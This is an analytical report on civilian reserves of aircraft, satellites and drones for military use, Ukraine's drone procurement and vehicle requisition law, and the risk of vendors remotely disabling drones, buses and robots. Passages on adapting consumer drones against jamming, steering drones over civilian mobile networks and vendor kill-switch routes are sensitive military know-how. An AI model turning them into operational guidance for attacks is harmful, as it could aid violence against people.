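The government has less peacetime business to offer airlines when wars end. In about 2014, as freight to and from Afghanistan declined, Air & Space Forces Magazine warned that far less money would be available for the carriers' contracts. The military can also reduce this business by buying its own transport aircraft. The magazine reported that General Norton Schwartz, a former head of Transportation Command, thought the Air Force could own about 200 C-17 transports before their running costs began to take money from the civil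 contracts. Even so, the number of carriers in the programme reached a record a decade after the decline in Afghan freight, probably because the government's parcel and ticket business does not depend on a war and because supplies for Ukraine brought new charter work.

Airlines also risk losing customers to rivals while their aircraft are away. Some cut their pledges after the Gulf War, and in the mid-1990s the government made participation a condition of its contracts for federal employees' tickets. This made leaving expensive for the large passenger airlines, but it did not reduce the risk of losing customers during a long activation, which has not been tested since 1991.

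The aircraft are also unsuitable for dangerous or rough airfields. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in 2006 Air Mobility Command had to move some loads to C-17s and C-5s because they had defensive equipment. The Mitchell Institute says the airlines' contracts rule out flights into obvious danger, and that some Army vehicles need a C-17, though these usually make up only about a tenth of a ground unit's total. The programme therefore uses airliners for the long, safe part of the journey.

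A shortage of suitable aircraft may be harder to fix. In November 2026 the head of the Air Force's transport fleet warned that industry was building too few wide-body aircraft to meet demand, which could weaken the reserve, Aviation Week's *USAF* reported. Boeing delivered its last 747 freighter in 2023. A new wide-body costs $150 million to $200 million, and many freighters now entering the market are former passenger jets better suited to light parcels than to military loads. Reed says his command monitors manufacturing delays and the carriers' finances, but it cannot speed up production.

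The Mitchell Institute wants a larger reserve. It points out that the programme included almost 15% of American airliners in the 1960s and includes about 7% today. Returning to the old share would more than double the fleet. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the reserve has grown from about 340 to 450 aircraft and modern airliners carry much more. The stronger argument is that a war in the Pacific would need far more transport than current plans assume. The planning minimum comes from a classified study, so outsiders cannot check it.

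Crews are another constraint. The military trains fewer pilots than it once did, so airlines have to train more of their own. Many reservists are also airline pilots, and in a long war the Air Force could call up the same people the airlines need to fly the reserve aircraft.

### A reserve of satellites

The idea of copying the air fleet for other technology is decades old. In *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Chenoweth (1990) examined the programme as an example for a possible reserve of commercial satellites. She identified three problems that both programmes would face: the government must offer incentives that companies want, commercial designs do not match military needs, and strict readiness requirements can discourage companies from joining.

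The US Space Force has since created such a reserve, the Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve. Companies agree in peacetime to provide extra services, such as satellite images or communications, in a crisis or war. The first agreements, in early 2025, went to four companies for space domain awareness (tracking objects in orbit) and were worth about $1.2 million in total. At that size, they were closer to a trial than to a satellite equivalent of the airline programme.

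Much of the airline bargain would also work for satellites. The US government is already a large customer for satellite communications and images, so it has business to offer. Little needs converting, because the company keeps operating the satellite and the military needs only the data or bandwidth. But a satellite serves many customers at once, so giving the military priority can mean cutting off others, including foreign governments. Commercial insurers generally exclude war damage in space too. The air fleet has a federal insurance scheme for that risk, and the space reserve would need something similar before companies could count on the government to bear the risk of an attack on their satellites.

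### A reserve of drones

Proposals for a civilian drone reserve are at a much earlier stage. In 2024 Atkinson said Transportation Command had "no concerted efforts" to bring electric or autonomous aircraft into the air fleet. He also said the command already used small operators for some work at poorly equipped airfields, including medical flights and last-mile deliveries. These companies hold a lighter certificate, called Part 135 after the section of the aviation rules that governs them. Several American drone-delivery companies have held the same certificate, so the military may already have a contracting route it could extend to them.

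Scott and Conley (2026), in *Applications and Assessments of Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles*, a paper for NASA's Ames Research Center, explore a reserve of civilian, industrial and military drones for disaster relief. They suggest a network among government agencies for handing over drones in an emergency, which they call "drafting". Planners would need to manage air traffic over a crowded disaster area. A ship or large aircraft could bring in drones when ports and roads were out of use. The drones could come from companies, the armed forces or hobbyists, but Scott and Conley don't settle on a source or say who would pay.

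The most detailed part of their paper is the design of a suitable aircraft, a battery-powered drone with six rotors. It weighs just under 55 pounds empty and can carry about 32 pounds 11 miles and return. With half that load and a second battery, it could reach 25 miles. As an observation aircraft, it could stay up for about 85 minutes. The estimated price is $45,000 to $55,000, compared with $2.5 million to $3.5 million for a light helicopter.

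Scott and Conley estimate running costs of about $54 per flight hour for the drone and $1,483 for the helicopter. They seem to have miscalculated the drone's insurance, entering $4 an hour when their assumed $12,000 a year and 300 flight hours come to $40. Correcting this raises the drone's total to about $90, still far below the helicopter's. But the helicopter carries far more, and the US military wants its cargo drones to carry at least 60 pounds over a similar distance. Two of the smaller drones might lift such a load together, but Scott and Conley do not test this.

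### Which parts of the bargain would transfer

A drone reserve would be easier to set up for disaster relief than for war, because most of the drones would come back. In war, the first difficulty is giving operators a reason to join. Airlines accept a small chance of a call-up in return for access to billions of dollars of work. Drone operators mostly serve farmers, builders, film-makers and retailers, and the armed forces buy their own drones and train their own pilots. Schwartz's worry about the C-17 applies here too, because the more drones the military owns, the less work it has to offer a reserve.

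A government could instead pay operators to take part. For 1,000 aircraft at $50,000 each, a yearly retainer of a tenth of the price would cost $5 million, compared with $50 million to buy them. The operators would also replace old models at their own expense, which matters because drones become outdated quickly. In the 1980s, for example, the Air Force paid to strengthen 19 of Pan Am's Boeing 747s to carry military cargo. Pan Am collapsed in 1991, which shows the risk of investing in a fleet someone else owns. Young drone companies may fail more often than airlines. Governments could also offer operators permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight, or regular deliveries between bases and hospitals, which would cost less and give the military practice with the aircraft.

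The airlines' insurance is affordable because the military keeps airliners away from danger, and by 2024 no shoulder-launched missile had hit an aircraft of the reserve fleet's carriers. Insurance would work differently for small drones, which armies in Ukraine lose constantly. Scott and Conley spread the cost of their airframe over 3,000 flight hours, or more than 4,000 delivery flights. If the drone survived only ten flights near a front, each 32-pound delivery would cost about $5,000 in lost aircraft. A government that insured the drone would in effect be buying it and paying after the loss. A simple purchase contract would be cheaper to run, and the manufacturer would know how many replacements to build.

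Inspections and staged call-ups should transfer easily to robot fleets. A military survey team could check in peacetime whether a company's drones can fly without a mobile network, how well they resist jamming and whether they stop working if the vendor closes an account. A contract could require the operator to fix any problems before being paid. It could also exclude models with banned foreign parts, though this might rule out many operators, since Chinese-made drones are common in the United States.

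Leaving the operator in control would keep the accounts, maps and trained staff in place, as it does in the air fleet. It would suit work behind the front, such as moving medical supplies between hospitals, inspecting damaged runways or mapping floods. Near the fighting, civilian pilots who guided attacks would lose their protection under the law of war. A drone company would have less reason than an airline to fear for its crew, since the pilots can be miles away, but it might well refuse a task for fear of losing its aircraft or its foreign customers.

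The government would also have less power over a drone operator that refused than it has over an airline. An airline that breaks its promise risks its share of contracts worth billions, while a drone operator would lose a retainer of perhaps $5,000 a year for each aircraft, one-tenth of the aircraft's purchase price. A company that expected to lose most of its fleet would do better to break the contract, unless the government had agreed to pay for the losses or could compel it by law.

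## Commercial drones and requisitioned vehicles in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Ukrainian army has taken trucks and cars from their owners by compulsory order. Over the same period, it has acquired its small drones almost entirely through gifts and purchases, although the law would have let the state take those too.

### From hobbyists to factories

After war began in the Donbas in 2014, hobbyists in volunteer groups such as Aerorozvidka used small civilian drones to scout for Ukrainian troops. In the first days of the full-scale invasion in 2022, the defence ministry appealed on Facebook to drone owners to give their aircraft to experienced pilots or to join patrols around Kyiv. Taking part was voluntary, and nobody seems to have counted how many drones the appeal brought in.

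Volunteers soon began buying camera drones from foreign shops with money raised in Ukraine and abroad. They bought mainly Mavic models made by DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market. In July 2022 the government started its own campaign, the Army of Drones, to collect donations of money and used hobby drones.

The army relied on gifts partly because it had no working way to buy equipment. *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on interviews with more than 50 officials, officers and company managers, reports that even the simplest purchase could take one or two years. The ministry could not buy first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles, because the military's equipment list had no name for them.

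On 24 March 2023, a government resolution began a two-year experiment in buying Ukrainian-made drones and jamming equipment, and private firms were able to expand production to hundreds of thousands of drones a year, according to StateWatch's *Порівняльний аналіз порядку закупівлі безпілотних систем* (2026), a Ukrainian comparison of procurement rules. The government also created a separate drone budget of 30 billion hryvnias, then about $800 million, and gave it to the state communications agency instead of the defence ministry. The budget was almost twice what the government spent that year on new equipment from the state-owned arms industry.

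Domestic production then replaced most of the imported aircraft. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and that more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Molloy calls this an increase of 900 per cent, but it is 900-fold. The 2025 figure equals the number the defence ministry had said it planned to buy that year, so it may be a target rather than a count. She says capacity could double in 2026 if foreign funding continues, and potentially reach 20 million. Doubling would give only nine million, so the higher figure must rest on further assumptions.

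The Ukrainian government planned to spend about 165 billion hryvnias ($4 billion) on drones and other equipment from the commercial sector in 2025, nearly a third of all spending on weapons. The defence ministry had 110 billion of this and the communications agency had the rest. If the ministry's share had paid for all 4.5 million FPV drones, each would have cost about 24,000 hryvnias on average, or a little under $600. Nearly 700 military units could also buy for themselves from an approved list, and the government sent 27 billion hryvnias directly to units over 11 months.

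Gifts are harder to measure. CSIS estimates that the commercial share of weapons spending approaches half once it includes volunteers' purchases and money from local authorities. Even a 45 per cent share would have required these two sources to add more than 100 billion hryvnias in 2025. Local authorities transferred 16 billion hryvnias to military units in 2023, and not all of it went on drones. The estimate therefore looks high, although gifts certainly continued after the state began to buy in bulk.

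The Ukrainian army got very few drones through compulsion. The clearest cases come from criminal investigations. Detectives in the Volyn region took six home-made drones from people who had flown cigarettes into Poland, and gave them to the army in February 2026 after a court released them, according to ESBU (2026), the state's economic crime agency. The army also got control boards, batteries and three laptops for programming the drones, which was most of what it needed to control them. A month earlier, detectives in Zakarpattia gave a unit some smugglers' drones and vehicles (ESBU, 2026). ESBU's *150 drones worth UAH 5 million* (2026) describes a larger delivery, but those drones were purchased. A company that had tried to export farm products illegally paid its taxes and contributed the money for them.

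These known seizures amount to a few dozen aircraft at most, while the state and donors bought millions. Officers may have taken some drones on the spot in 2022 without leaving a public record, but that would not change the proportions much.

### What had to change

Military units first used camera drones to find targets and show gunners where their shells had landed, and some units fitted them to drop small munitions. Large multirotor drones, of the kind that farmers use for spraying, became night bombers, and racing-style FPV drones became one-way weapons. The Times' *Death from above* (2024) reported that FPV drones had gone from prototypes based on hobbyists' drones to dominating the front line in 15 months.

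Several features that suit civilian owners hindered troops at the front. Consumer drones use a few well-known radio bands, so an enemy knows which frequencies to jam. Many depend on satellite positioning, which an enemy can also disrupt. Some broadcast an identification signal that can give away the pilot's position, and geo-fencing keeps some out of certain areas. Early FPV drones sent back unencrypted analogue video, so Russian troops who tuned a receiver to the right frequency could watch it and work out where the drone was going.

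Short range was another weakness of unmodified commercial drones. A Ukrainian soldier told Molloy that a Mavic from the shop could fly about 3 km, while his unit's modified ones could go 15 km out and back if the unit was lucky and met no jamming.

When jamming cuts the control link of an unmodified drone, the aircraft may hover, land or try to fly home. If it also cannot determine its position, it may drift or crash. By 2023 Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front, mostly directed against drones, according to a report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"*. RUSI added that the Russians tended not to do the coordination needed to keep these systems from interfering with one another.

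Ukrainian units and manufacturers responded by moving to other radio bands and to digital links that hop between frequencies. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and others can guide themselves over the last part of an attack. The wider range of frequencies forced both sides to field more jammers, and jamming coverage along the front still has gaps. But each change also made the aircraft less like the retail product. Ukrainian firms now make a Mavic replacement, which soldiers call the "Shmavik", partly to depend less on Chinese suppliers.

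FPV drones were easier to alter than camera drones because they were not locked. Righetti and Boulanin note that many Ukrainian makers of one-way drones use Betaflight, a free flight-control program that hobbyists developed. DJI kept some control over its drones and restricted sales to both Russia and Ukraine.

### How long a drone lasted

RUSI published the best-known figures for drone service life in late 2022, using data from the first months of the invasion. A quadcopter lasted about three flights and a fixed-wing drone about six, and Ukraine had lost roughly 90 per cent of the drones it used. The Washington Post's *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology. Whoever masters it wins* (September 2023) still cited the three- and six-flight figures. By then, RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. At that rate, the 5,000 drones that Ukrainian companies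 made in 2022 would have lasted about two weeks.

Nobody knows how many suitable drones Ukrainian civilians owned when the invasion began. If they owned 50,000 and the army had obtained every one, the drones would have lasted five months at the 2023 rate of loss.

Later figures are much higher and inconsistent. Molloy says that Ukrainian monthly use rose from about 10,000 in 2024 to an average of more than 200,000 in 2025. RUSI had already found losses of 10,000 a month in 2023, so her 2024 figure is probably too low and the growth less abrupt. Small Wars Journal reports that 16,000 to 17,000 small drones take off every day and that 80 to 90 per cent of them fail to complete their missions, for reasons including gunfire, jamming and technical faults. That would be about half a million flights a month, so the figure probably covers both armies or a later date.

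These rates are hard to compare with the early service lives because the type of drone has changed. A camera drone that comes back can fly again, but an FPV drone is lost in one attack even when the attack succeeds. The army's accounting now reflects this difference. BRDO's *Write-off of military property* (2025) describes rules under which one report can cover all the drones a unit launches in 24 hours, much as it might cover shells.

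Purpose-built military drones did not necessarily last longer than cheap civilian ones, which were easier to replace. Ukraine lost 26 Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, armed drones that cost about $5 million each, and by the summer of 2022 had stopped flying them over the front.

### Taking trucks and cars

The state had a much older system for requisitioning vehicles. Article 6 of the mobilisation law, *Про мобілізаційну підготовку та мобілізацію*, establishes a "military transport duty". It applies to public bodies, companies and private owners, and covers "vehicles and equipment", including boats. During mobilisation the army may use them without paying, and it must return them within 30 calendar days of the announcement of demobilisation.

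The requisition procedure starts with reports that companies must file twice a year, by 20 June and 20 December, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *By June 20, all companies must submit a report* (2025). The reports list each company's vehicles and equipment, their technical condition and the employees who work with them. They go to the territorial recruitment centres, which also conscript soldiers, so a company that declares a truck also identifies its driver to the conscription office.

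The authorities use these lists and state registers to decide in advance how many vehicles of each type a company must supply. The Cabinet limits this to a percentage of the company's vehicles, which varies by industry. The head of the local administration then issues an order stating what the company must deliver, where and by when. Officials record each vehicle's owner, condition and book value when they take it.

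From the start of general mobilisation, owners may not sell, lease or pledge an earmarked vehicle. They may send it to a neighbouring region for up to a month if they first tell the recruitment centre, but they may not send it to any other region. A citizen who owns only one vehicle may keep it.

A separate law, on property under martial law, allows the state to take ownership. *Forced Alienation of Property*, a guide from UkraineInvest, the government's investment office, describes the procedure. People often confuse the two procedures, even in court.

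| | Military transport duty | Compulsory alienation under martial law |
|---|---|---|
| Property covered | Vehicles and equipment | Any private property |
| Who decides | Local state administration | Military command, with the local authority's agreement except where there is fighting |
| What the army gets | Free use | Ownership |
| Payment | Compensation for damage | Full value, beforehand or, if that is impossible, later |
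| Return | Within 30 days of demobilisation | By court order after martial law, if the property survives and the former owner wants it |

An owner who gets property back after compulsory alienation must repay the compensation, less a reasonable fee for its use. The owner may instead ask for other property in exchange, where possible.

### Companies, courts and compensation

Recruitment centres are increasingly penalising company officials for failing to report vehicles. They issued an average of about 20 such rulings a year before 2022, 161 in 2023, 278 in 2025 and 263 in the first five months of 2026, according to figures from the data company OpenDataBot in Korabelov.info's *More than 7 million for a paperwork mistake* (2026). The responsible official can be fined 34,000 to 59,500 hryvnias (roughly $800 to $1,400).

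Companies must report even if they own no vehicles. Without a report, officials cannot tell whether a company has no vehicles or is hiding them. An appeal court upheld a fine of 34,000 hryvnias over a firm that had no vehicles or staff and did hardly any business, according to *TCCs require businesses to submit transport reports even if none exist* (2026) in the legal newspaper Sud.ua. Courts have cancelled other fines because officials broke procedure, for example by not properly notifying the accused of the hearing.

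The law firm KMP argues in *Mobilization of vehicles for military needs* that the transport duty allowed the army to use vehicles for free only during mobilisation without martial law, as in 2014. Once martial law began in February 2022, the army should have taken vehicles only by compulsory alienation, with payment. The firm says officials continued the earlier practice "by inertia".

This reading had some support in the older wording of Article 6, which KMP summarises as applying where martial law was not in force. Parliament rewrote the article in April 2024, and the new text provides for free use during mobilisation without that condition. The reading may therefore still help owners whose vehicles the army took before the change, but it looks weak for later cases.

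A haulage firm that lost a truck to a lawful requisition order in March 2022 had been without it for more than four years by mid-2026, with no rent and no return date. The percentage limits presumably prevent the army from taking a whole fleet, but a small firm may still lose the vehicle it most needs.

Owners who ask the courts to return their vehicles usually fail. In July 2022 a task force in the Cherkasy region took a woman's car for a military unit. An appeal court partly sided with her, reasoning that the task force could consider taking cars from drunk drivers but that this was not such a case. The Grand Chamber of the Supreme Court disagreed in October 2024 (Ukrainian Judiciary, *Task Force for consideration of compulsory alienation of property*, 2024). It found that an authorised body had taken the car lawfully, and that a claim for its return was the wrong remedy because the state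 now owned it.

On 11 February 2026, Ukraine's Supreme Court overturned lower-court rulings that had ordered the return of a requisitioned car to its owner, a person with a disability. The owner had complained that the expert valued the car only after the army took it, and was not given the car to inspect. The court found that flaws in the valuation were not enough to require a vehicle's return during martial law, and that the owner's protection was mainly financial, according to Sud.ua's *Vehicles Seized for the Needs of the Armed Forces of Ukraine* (2026).

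Sud.ua reports that compensation takes 8 to 14 months on average to arrive and that official valuations are often 30 to 50 per cent below the market price. Some officials also ask owners to sign papers recording a "voluntary transfer", which would deprive them of the guaranteed compensation.

Payment for property taken through mobilisation can take much longer. The Supreme Court of Ukraine held in September 2023 that the state must pay within five budget periods after martial law ends. If martial law ended in 2027, the last payments could come in 2032. Fleet operators therefore have a strong reason to prefer a sale or a paid contract, even at a poor price.

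### Do these rules reach drones and robots?

The transport duty probably does not reach small drones in practice. "Equipment" is a broad word, and a lawyer could argue that a cargo drone is a means of transport. But Article 6 lists the registers whose data must go to the recruitment centres, and these cover motor vehicles, ships and boats, tractors, and farm and road-building machinery, not drones. Without a drone register, officials would depend on companies to declare their drones and would have no simple way to find those owned by hobbyists.

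The exemption for a citizen's only vehicle would also be odd if it covered drones. A person with one drone and no car could keep the drone, while a person with a drone and a car could lose one of them.

A tracked cargo robot fits the words "vehicles and equipment" more easily than a drone does. Borrowing one on condition of return would still be awkward, because the army loses many such machines. Compulsory alienation suits both kinds of robot better, since it covers any private property and ends in payment. Under it, the state could lawfully have taken every privately owned drone in Ukraine.

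The state's other wartime powers could help with working control. Under martial law, the authorities may use companies' facilities and workforce for defence and may replace managers who perform their duties badly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukrainian Laws in Wartime* (2025), a guide for businesses. These powers would let them direct a drone operator's pilots and engineers along with its aircraft, but would not help with a vendor abroad.

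Under the mobilisation law, companies can also set up "special formations" in peacetime, including road transport and aviation units, and hand them over to the armed forces on mobilisation. This arrangement would suit a robot fleet. Unlike a list of individual vehicles, such a unit has its own staff and has prepared for the task. It resembles the American air reserve more than a requisition, although the company does not keep control of the unit. The law does not mention drone formations, but "aviation" is broad enough to include them.

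### Russian practice

Russia also entered the war short of small drones, and its soldiers relied on the same Chinese models. Volunteers and soldiers' families bought many of them. In August 2022 Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the Russian General Staff, described the Mavic as a symbol of modern warfare. Russia then expanded its production, as Ukraine did, and President Vladimir Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024.

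Russian units have also built new weapons around cheap airframes. In one tactic, the Molniya, a simple fixed-wing drone, carries a smaller FPV drone towards the front and releases it there. Molloy also describes drones with Ukrainian SIM cards, which let a pilot steer them through Ukraine's civilian mobile networks. These drones work around jamming by using networks that Ukrainian civilians need.

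Russia does not appear to have seized privately owned drones on a significant scale, but it has the legal means to do so. It has its own military transport duty, and under martial law its authorities may take property for defence and pay for it later. In October 2022 Putin declared martial law in the four Ukrainian regions that Russia claimed to have annexed. Other states do not recognise the annexation, so the Hague Regulations on occupied territory still apply there.

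Drones would be easier to find in Russia, where owners must register all but the lightest models, but Russia bought and built its drones, as Ukraine did. The Russian government has few scruples about private property, so if it did not seize hobby drones, there were probably few worth collecting.

### Ground robots

Both armies began using more ground robots in 2024, mostly small wheeled or tracked carriers that bring supplies to forward positions and take wounded soldiers back. Some carry weapons. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with ground and air robots and no infantry. Officials then planned to supply about 15,000 ground robots in 2025.

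The army gets these machines through purchases. The State Tax Service of Ukraine announced in August 2026 that sales of ground robots for defence would be exempt from value-added tax until martial law ends, including sales under state contracts and defence procurement agreements. CSIS also lists ground vehicles among the systems the separate drone market now supplies.

Ukraine had no large civilian fleet of ground robots to requisition. Manufacturers could buy motors, batteries, cameras and radios on the civilian market, but they designed the vehicles for military work from the start. Flying drones, by contrast, were already on sale as finished products early on. A country with thousands of delivery robots on its pavements would have more to requisition, although robots made for smooth paving would not get far in mud.

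### A reserve of machines or of people?

One reading of this history is that civilian drones are a military reserve that a country can call on at once. The early weeks support this reading, because drones and people who could fly them were already available when the army's purchasing system did not even have a name for the product. Conversion was quick and cheap. The drones also helped most when other equipment was short, as volunteers had found since 2014.

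People who make this case often cite the results of drone warfare. Molloy reports that tactical drones cause 60 to 70 per cent of Russian equipment losses and about 80 per cent of casualties, but these figures describe 2024 to 2026, when most of the drones were Ukrainian products designed for the war.

CSIS uses "commercial" to cover weapons that private companies develop and sell to the army, so the commercial sector includes factories that make only attack drones. Nearly a third of weapons spending therefore went to private industry, but not necessarily on civilian machines.

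According to the other reading, the original stock mattered only briefly, and the ability to replace and redesign drones mattered more. The loss rates favour this view. So does the speed of change, since some manufacturers update their designs every month and a drone that worked in spring may be useless by autumn. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) argue that the results come from "the crew", meaning soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools together, and that drones do not create a system of drone warfare by themselves.

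The second reading is better supported for the machines, but much of the crew came from civilian life too. Hobbyists knew how to build, repair and fly small drones, and their free software became the basis of a weapons industry. This knowledge was part of Ukraine's latent military capacity and outlasted the aircraft. The army had no formal specialisation for drone operators when the war began, but it now has several, along with a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces.

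Requisitioning drones would have added little, because many owners gave theirs willingly and the state could not easily have found the rest. The state also needed the owners' goodwill, since hobbyists would probably be more willing to stay and train others if they had donated their drones than if officials had taken them. Trucks were better suited to requisition because the state had registers of them and they lasted much longer than drones, which survived about three flights.

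Ukraine's western borders stayed open, so volunteers could buy drones in Warsaw or Berlin and have them at the front within days. This gave Ukraine access to the stock of electronics shops across Europe and to the Chinese factories that supplied them. An island under blockade would have only the drones already on its territory. Requisition would matter more there, but the requisitioned drones might last only a few weeks or months.

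## When the vendor keeps the switch

The camera drones that volunteers bought for Ukraine in 2022 kept flying after their maker, DJI, stopped selling to either side, because they carry most of what they need to fly. An interceptor drone that a pilot steers through a satellite depends on another company's service for the whole flight. In October 2026, Ukrainian interceptors began to lose their satellite link whenever they flew faster than about 160 km/h, and some units cancelled missions.

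Remote disabling means stopping or limiting a machine from a distance, by withdrawing a service, locking an account or changing software. When the vendor has to send the machine a command or a new program, an army can often prevent that by unplugging an antenna. This doesn't help when the vendor only has to stop supplying a service, because the machine needs the connection to receive it.

### What stops, and how soon

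The times below are rough, since they depend on how the vendor designed the machine.

| What the vendor supplies | What stops without it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Activation and accounts | New machines will not start; staff cannot log in | At once for new machines, otherwise when the login expires |
| Signed software updates | Repairs to faults and adaptation to new threats | Months |
| Permission to fly in an area | Flight inside the forbidden zone | When the drone or its app next downloads the list of zones |
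| Cloud dispatch | New jobs for the fleet | Minutes |
| Maps and live data | Driving on changed roads; precise positioning | Weeks for stored maps, seconds for live data |
| Remote operators | Help for vehicles that get stuck | Hours |
| Spare parts | Repairs | Days for small drones, months for vehicles |

Activation is the step at which a new machine contacts the vendor's server for permission to start. An activated drone will usually fly without further contact, but an army that seized a warehouse of boxed drones would need the vendor to activate each one.

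Withdrawing updates takes the longest to harm the army, because the robots keep running the program they have. But the signature check described earlier prevents the army from installing its own software, so it would gradually fall behind as the enemy improved its jammers. The vendor can also send an update that limits the robots, and they will accept it because its signature is genuine.

Fleets under cloud dispatch, which get their jobs from a company's servers, stop soonest. If the company shut off the servers, the vehicles would finish their trips or pull over. If it withdrew only the remote staff, each vehicle would run until it met something it could not interpret, then wait. In a city under attack, with debris and diverted traffic, much of the fleet could be stuck within hours.

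A lack of spare parts takes effect more slowly but is harder to get around. A small drone needs new propellers and batteries constantly. On some larger machines, the electronics reject a replacement part until a dealer registers it with the vendor's software, so even parts from scrapped machines may not help.

### DJI and its limits on flight

In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, publicly asked DJI to block the drones that Russian forces were using. He alleged that the drones helped guide missiles, a claim the Associated Press' *Ukraine appeals Chinese civilian drone maker to stop use by Russia* (2022) attributed to the Ukrainian government. According to the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine calls on Chinese drone maker DJI to stop use by Russia*, DJI answered that it could not deactivate individual drones but could impose the software limits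 that normally keep drones away from airports.

Those limits apply to places, whoever owns the drone, so a no-fly zone over Ukraine would have stopped Ukrainian drones too. In 2017 DJI had already put most of Iraq and Syria off limits, which TweakTown's *Ukraine wants DJI to ground its drones used by Russia* describes as preventing fighters from using the drones to drop weapons. "Preventing" is probably too strong, because an owner who never connected the drone to the internet would not have received the new zone.

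Fedorov also asked DJI to act on AeroScope, its drone detection system. DJI replied that all its recent drones broadcast flight information to AeroScope receivers, and that this was one reason they were unsuitable for military missions (DroneXL, 2022). A Russian unit with a receiver could use the broadcast to find the pilot. Ukrainian officials accused DJI of letting Russian receivers work while Ukrainian ones failed. DJI denied favouring either side, and no public evidence has settled the matter. In 2023 German researchers showed that ordinary radio equipment could decode the signal, so restricting who could buy a receiver had given pilots little protection.

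On 26 April 2022, DJI (2022) announced that it would temporarily suspend all business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its legal obligations. The company gave different reasons for the decision. Gordon (2022), in *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*, quotes a statement that the decision was about its principles and not about any country. A spokesperson told Caixin that the review was to ensure compliance with the law, including China's Export Control Law (*Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine*, 2022).

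DJI's halt covered official sales, not drones that people already owned, and both armies kept buying through other countries. It did little to keep civilian drones out of the war. To stop their use completely, DJI would have had to control its retailers worldwide or use its software against its own customers.

DJI has since given up much of its control over where drones fly. It replaced its compulsory no-fly zones with warnings based on aviation authorities' data, in parts of Europe from January 2024 and in the United States from January 2025. In most places the pilot now decides whether to go ahead. DJI could presumably restore the old restrictions with an update, but they would stop fewer military drones now, because soldiers on both sides in Ukraine install altered software that removes the limits.

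### The farm machines from Melitopol

In spring 2022 Russian troops occupying Melitopol took machinery from a farm-equipment dealer. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, said the troops shipped it more than 700 miles to Chechnya but could not use any of it because somebody had locked it remotely. The report relied on one Ukrainian businessman in the area.

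Other evidence supports parts of this account. DW, the German broadcaster, found that the dealer, Agrotek-Invest, had described the thefts several times on Facebook. Väderstad, the Swedish maker of some of the machines, commented on the posts that the machines had been remotely locked. Satellite tracking placed the equipment in Grozny, the Chechen capital, and a nearby village. The theft and the locking of at least some machines therefore look well established. The claim that the thieves tried and failed to start the harvesters in Chechnya still depends on the businessman's account.

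The reports also differ on how many machines were disabled. The troops took 27, worth almost $5 million, but Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, says only that some of them were disabled. Farm Equipment, an American trade magazine, credits the dealer with disabling them, not John Deere, which made the harvesters. If that is right, a local business can have the power to lock a machine, as well as its maker. These machines were still the dealer's stock, so its staff would have had access to them. An occupier who captured such a dealer's office and logins might be able to unlock its machines.

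A lock that stops a thief would also stop Ukraine's own army if it lawfully requisitioned the same harvesters, unless the dealer cooperated. The locked machines in Chechnya were probably still worth something for their engines, tyres and metal.

### Chinese buses and a humanoid robot

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. They were a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the VDL bus could not receive software over the air. The Yutong bus could, and Yutong had access to its battery and power supply control system over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card.

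Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. It did not report that Yutong had done so, or that the testers had stopped a bus this way. The cameras were not connected to the internet, so they could not send pictures to China. Experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese software-update platform that Yutong used, and the platform's provider fixed them after the experts reported them.

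Some reports of the test were more definite than Ruter's. Fortune (2025) wrote that the test had shown the manufacturer could remotely turn the buses off, and RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, wrote that Yutong could disable them "at will". EVMagz, a trade publication, kept to Ruter's wording and reported that Norway had about 850 Yutong buses. In Denmark, the operator Movia began to review its risk assessments, according to Nordisk Bil. The test showed a route to the power system, which is a good reason to act, but it gave no evidence of the maker's intentions.

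Ruter found the fault fairly easy to contain. The bus's systems are loosely connected, with only one route between the outside world and its critical functions, so a firewall can block that route. Ruter is also delaying signals to the bus so its staff can inspect updates before they arrive. Its experts compare today's buses to a car from 2016 and expect later models to be harder to isolate as they gain more driver assistance and the kind of autonomy that driverless cars already have.

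Humanoid robots raise the same problem and carry more sensors. In 2025 researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, reverse-engineered the software of the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. They found that the robot regularly sent data about its condition to servers in China without telling its user. They also found that its encryption partly hid the robot's internal settings from its owner but was too weak to keep out a determined attacker.

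The study is good evidence of a data link that owners did not know about. It did not show Unitree stopping a robot, and a G1 can also walk using a hand controller, so cutting its connection might not disable it. For an army, the outgoing data would be the more immediate danger, since a requisitioned robot that contacts its maker could reveal its location and when soldiers are using it.

### Starlink over Kherson in 2022

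Starlink is the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's American company SpaceX. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals by April 2025, about half of them bought by Poland. Ukraine uses them for communications and flying drones.

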